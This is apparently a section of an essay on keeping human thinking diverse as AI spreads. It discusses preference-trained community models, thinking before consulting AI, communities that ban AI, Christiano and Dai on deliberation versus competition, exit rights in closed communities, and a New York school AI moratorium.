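Mixing the agents did little by itself. Who had influence mattered more, though hardly at all on the science questions. Agents gave weak or wrong evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source. Das and Roy recovered much of the loss with a rule that made agents discount status when the evidence pointed the other way. Towns may not behave like AI agents, but people also defer to prestige, and the best-known AI system may not be the most reliable on a town's particular question.

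### Training a system on a community's own judgments

A community could train an AI system to judge answers by its members' standards. The usual method is to generate several replies to a request, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to give more replies of that kind. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), this failed when the replies were too alike. For example, some people who ask for help with a bereavement want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every reply is secular, their choices can't show that some of them wanted a religious one.

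Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and tested 21 models on the same requests. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. Nearly all of the models' English replies favoured secular values and self-expression, and the replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. When the usual method was used to generate sets of four replies, only 15 per cent of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values.

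When the researchers asked a model for four replies that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. Asking a single model for diverse replies produced better training material than collecting ordinary replies from all 21 models. The models could already express a wider range of values, but did so only when asked. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

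Training of this kind does more to protect a community's standards than to keep its sources of information independent. A monastery's system might reflect the monastery's values and still repeat the factual errors of the general model it is built on. Small communities may also struggle to supply enough judgments, and somebody has to decide whose judgments count. If the majority decides, dissenters will have to use a system that reflects the majority's views. The system also learns what members approve of now, so it may be slow to suggest that they are mistaken.

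Variety between systems is sometimes dangerous. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that developers want models to follow safety rules uniformly. A community free to train its own system might remove protections that outsiders depend on.

### Deciding before asking

A measure with fewer drawbacks is for people to work out their own answers before they consult AI. This keeps their sources separate while they come up with options, and they can still use AI afterwards to criticize or improve their answers.

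In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some worked without AI, some received metaphors from it, and some wrote their own metaphor before AI helped them explain it. Metaphors from people who had received AI ideas were more alike than those from people who worked without AI. People who wrote their own metaphor first showed no detectable loss of variety in their metaphors, but their explanations were more uniform.

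*Timing Matters* (2025), an earlier experiment, gives weaker support. People who thought alone before using AI came up with ideas less like the AI's than people who used it from the start did, but their ideas were not significantly more diverse.

Experienced forecasters may already trust their own judgment enough to resist AI influence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tracked human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts moved towards the AI systems' forecasts, but no more than expected if people were just learning what was true. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and forecasters who outperform the AI have unusually good reasons to ignore it.

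The main difficulty is that people have a reason to ask AI first. Independent judges in Dong and Yakura's experiment rated AI-supplied metaphors and their explanations as more apt, and also as more original when the writers were native English speakers. The method that preserved variety did little or nothing to raise the ratings of non-native speakers. A town council could write down its own proposals and reasons before opening the chatbot, but a council in a hurry will be tempted to skip this step.

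### Communities without AI

A community that doesn't use AI keeps its sources separate from everyone else's, except for what it learns from neighbours who do. In the simulation by O'Brien and colleagues, heavy AI use did the least harm when half the agents had no AI and the rest could copy their discoveries.

Some real communities have made this choice for reasons of their own. According to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), the Skver Hasidim, a strictly Orthodox Jewish community, banned AI after ChatGPT appeared, calling it a "window into heresy". Hasidic communities elsewhere in the United States are now debating whether to allow it. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that strictly Orthodox rabbis see AI as a threat to the whole social fabric. But some Amish groups in Ohio that reject cars and television have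 taken up ChatGPT enthusiastically, according to ponder's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*. A society therefore can't assume that its most traditional communities will preserve a way of thinking without AI.

A community that abstains from AI can miss out on valuable ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth by customers' interest in buying, though they were also more alike. Other communities benefit from the abstention only if they can learn what the abstainers have found, but a group that bans AI to keep out dangerous ideas may have little wish to exchange ideas with outsiders.

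### Separating deliberation from competition

All these measures are meant to protect independent thought from AI. In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that competition is a threat too, and that AI might protect people from it. He uses "deliberation" to include thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, and "competition" to include making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes communities to adopt whatever ideas spread best, and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first.

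People could try to halt competition until they have finished thinking, but they would have to stop much economic development as well as war. Christiano prefers to let competition continue but keep it from affecting the result of deliberation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI system that reliably does what its owner intends. The systems could earn money and keep Alice and Bob safe while the two think at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they can tell the systems how to use what the systems have gained.

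The plan becomes harder when Alice and Bob talk to each other. They need to talk to learn and to settle their differences, but each has a motive to mislead the other. Christiano considers letting them deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. Each would then miss what the other could teach, and either might have turned hostile by the time they met again. One reader worried that persuasion could become so powerful that only small communities whose members trust one another could still deliberate. Mistrust would then keep their insights from reaching anyone else. In Hong and Page's terms, each solver would go on searching, but none would accept and improve another's solution.

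Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, asked whether competition is the only reason people deliberate as well as they do. Dai thinks modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies adopted them to avoid conquest or improve living conditions. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do.

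Christiano partly agreed. A community that reasons badly normally loses out to others, and he found the prospect of removing that check "a bit scary". But he saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai had no direct evidence of permanent decline either, but he pointed to signs of decline in current politics. He guessed that humanity could lose more than half of its future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from failures that are harder to avoid.

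Dai's history fits some cases, such as Japan's adoption of Western science in the nineteenth century to avoid foreign domination. But a society can win a war for reasons unrelated to the quality of its thinking, so conquest is an unreliable test of ideas as well as a brutal one. Christiano suggested that states might instead compete to be good places to live. This would be a better test, as long as people know what life is like elsewhere and can move.

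### The freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas bases his defence of self-governing communities on this freedom. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a good society to a group of islands, where communities live under their own authorities and tolerate one another. A community may treat its members in ways that most liberals would condemn, as long as it does not stop them from leaving. Leaving need not be easy, but there must be a wider society that will take in those who leave. Manor calls this type of order "laissez-faire polycentricity", because it gives people the greatest possible freedom to create, join and leave communities.

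Kukathas accepts that some people, including children, will suffer in communities that outsiders tolerate. But he argues that a state with the power to correct every community can also be wrong, and can impose its mistakes on all of them. This is close to Mill's argument from fallibility. It is persuasive where people reasonably disagree about how to live, but much less so when a community hides abuse that nearly everyone, including its own members, would condemn.

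Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls receive less education than boys, marry young and learn to put obedience first. A woman who leaves may lose everyone she loves. A right to leave does little for her if she can't realistically use it, or if she wants to stay and be treated better.

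People can also be unable to afford to leave a community. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for changing their religion had no right to a share of its property. Hutterites own everything in common, so a member who leaves may have no money or property after decades of work.

If people can't leave, outsiders can learn little from their community's survival about whether its way of life is good. Members also have less power to demand changes, because leaders don't have to fear losing them. The economist Albert Hirschman described this connection in 1970, but he also saw that easy exit can silence criticism, since the people who care most about a decline in quality may leave first. Those who remain will then be more alike, which could make the group more extreme.

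Closed communities can also keep their errors from anyone who might correct them. In 2016 an Australian royal commission reported that the Jehovah's Witnesses in Australia had recorded allegations of child sexual abuse against 1,006 members since 1950. The commission found no evidence that the organization had reported any of the allegations to the police. Its rules required a confession or two witnesses before elders could take formal action, and abusers rarely act in front of witnesses.

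The obvious safeguards are schooling that tells children about life elsewhere, outside investigation of abuse, and money for people who leave. All of them require contact with the wider society, so a community that has them can keep much of its independence but cannot be completely closed.

### Choosing protection and imposing it

A government can protect people who did not ask for protection. In September 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for public-school pupils up to eighth grade (The Jewish Press, *Mayor Announces One-Year Ban on AI Use in NYC Public Schools*, 2026). The policy may protect children's learning, but schools that want the tools can't use them. It also covers the whole city, but if the mayor had applied it to a randomly chosen half of the schools, teachers could have compared the results.

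The Skver community chose its ban itself, but members who disagree may feel it is imposed on them, and children have no say. A chatbot might also give someone thinking of leaving a private way to ask about life outside. Protecting the community's independence from AI could therefore make its members rely more on their leaders.

If governments leave the choice to communities, too few may choose to protect their independence. A town that looks for solutions without AI makes slower progress, while its neighbours can copy whatever it finds. Forcing some towns to go without AI would make them worse off for everyone else's benefit. A government could instead pay communities to do without AI for a few years and publish what they learn. But the volunteers, like Owen's settlers at New Harmony, would probably be unusual people, so other towns would find it hard to tell whether the same approach would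 work for them.
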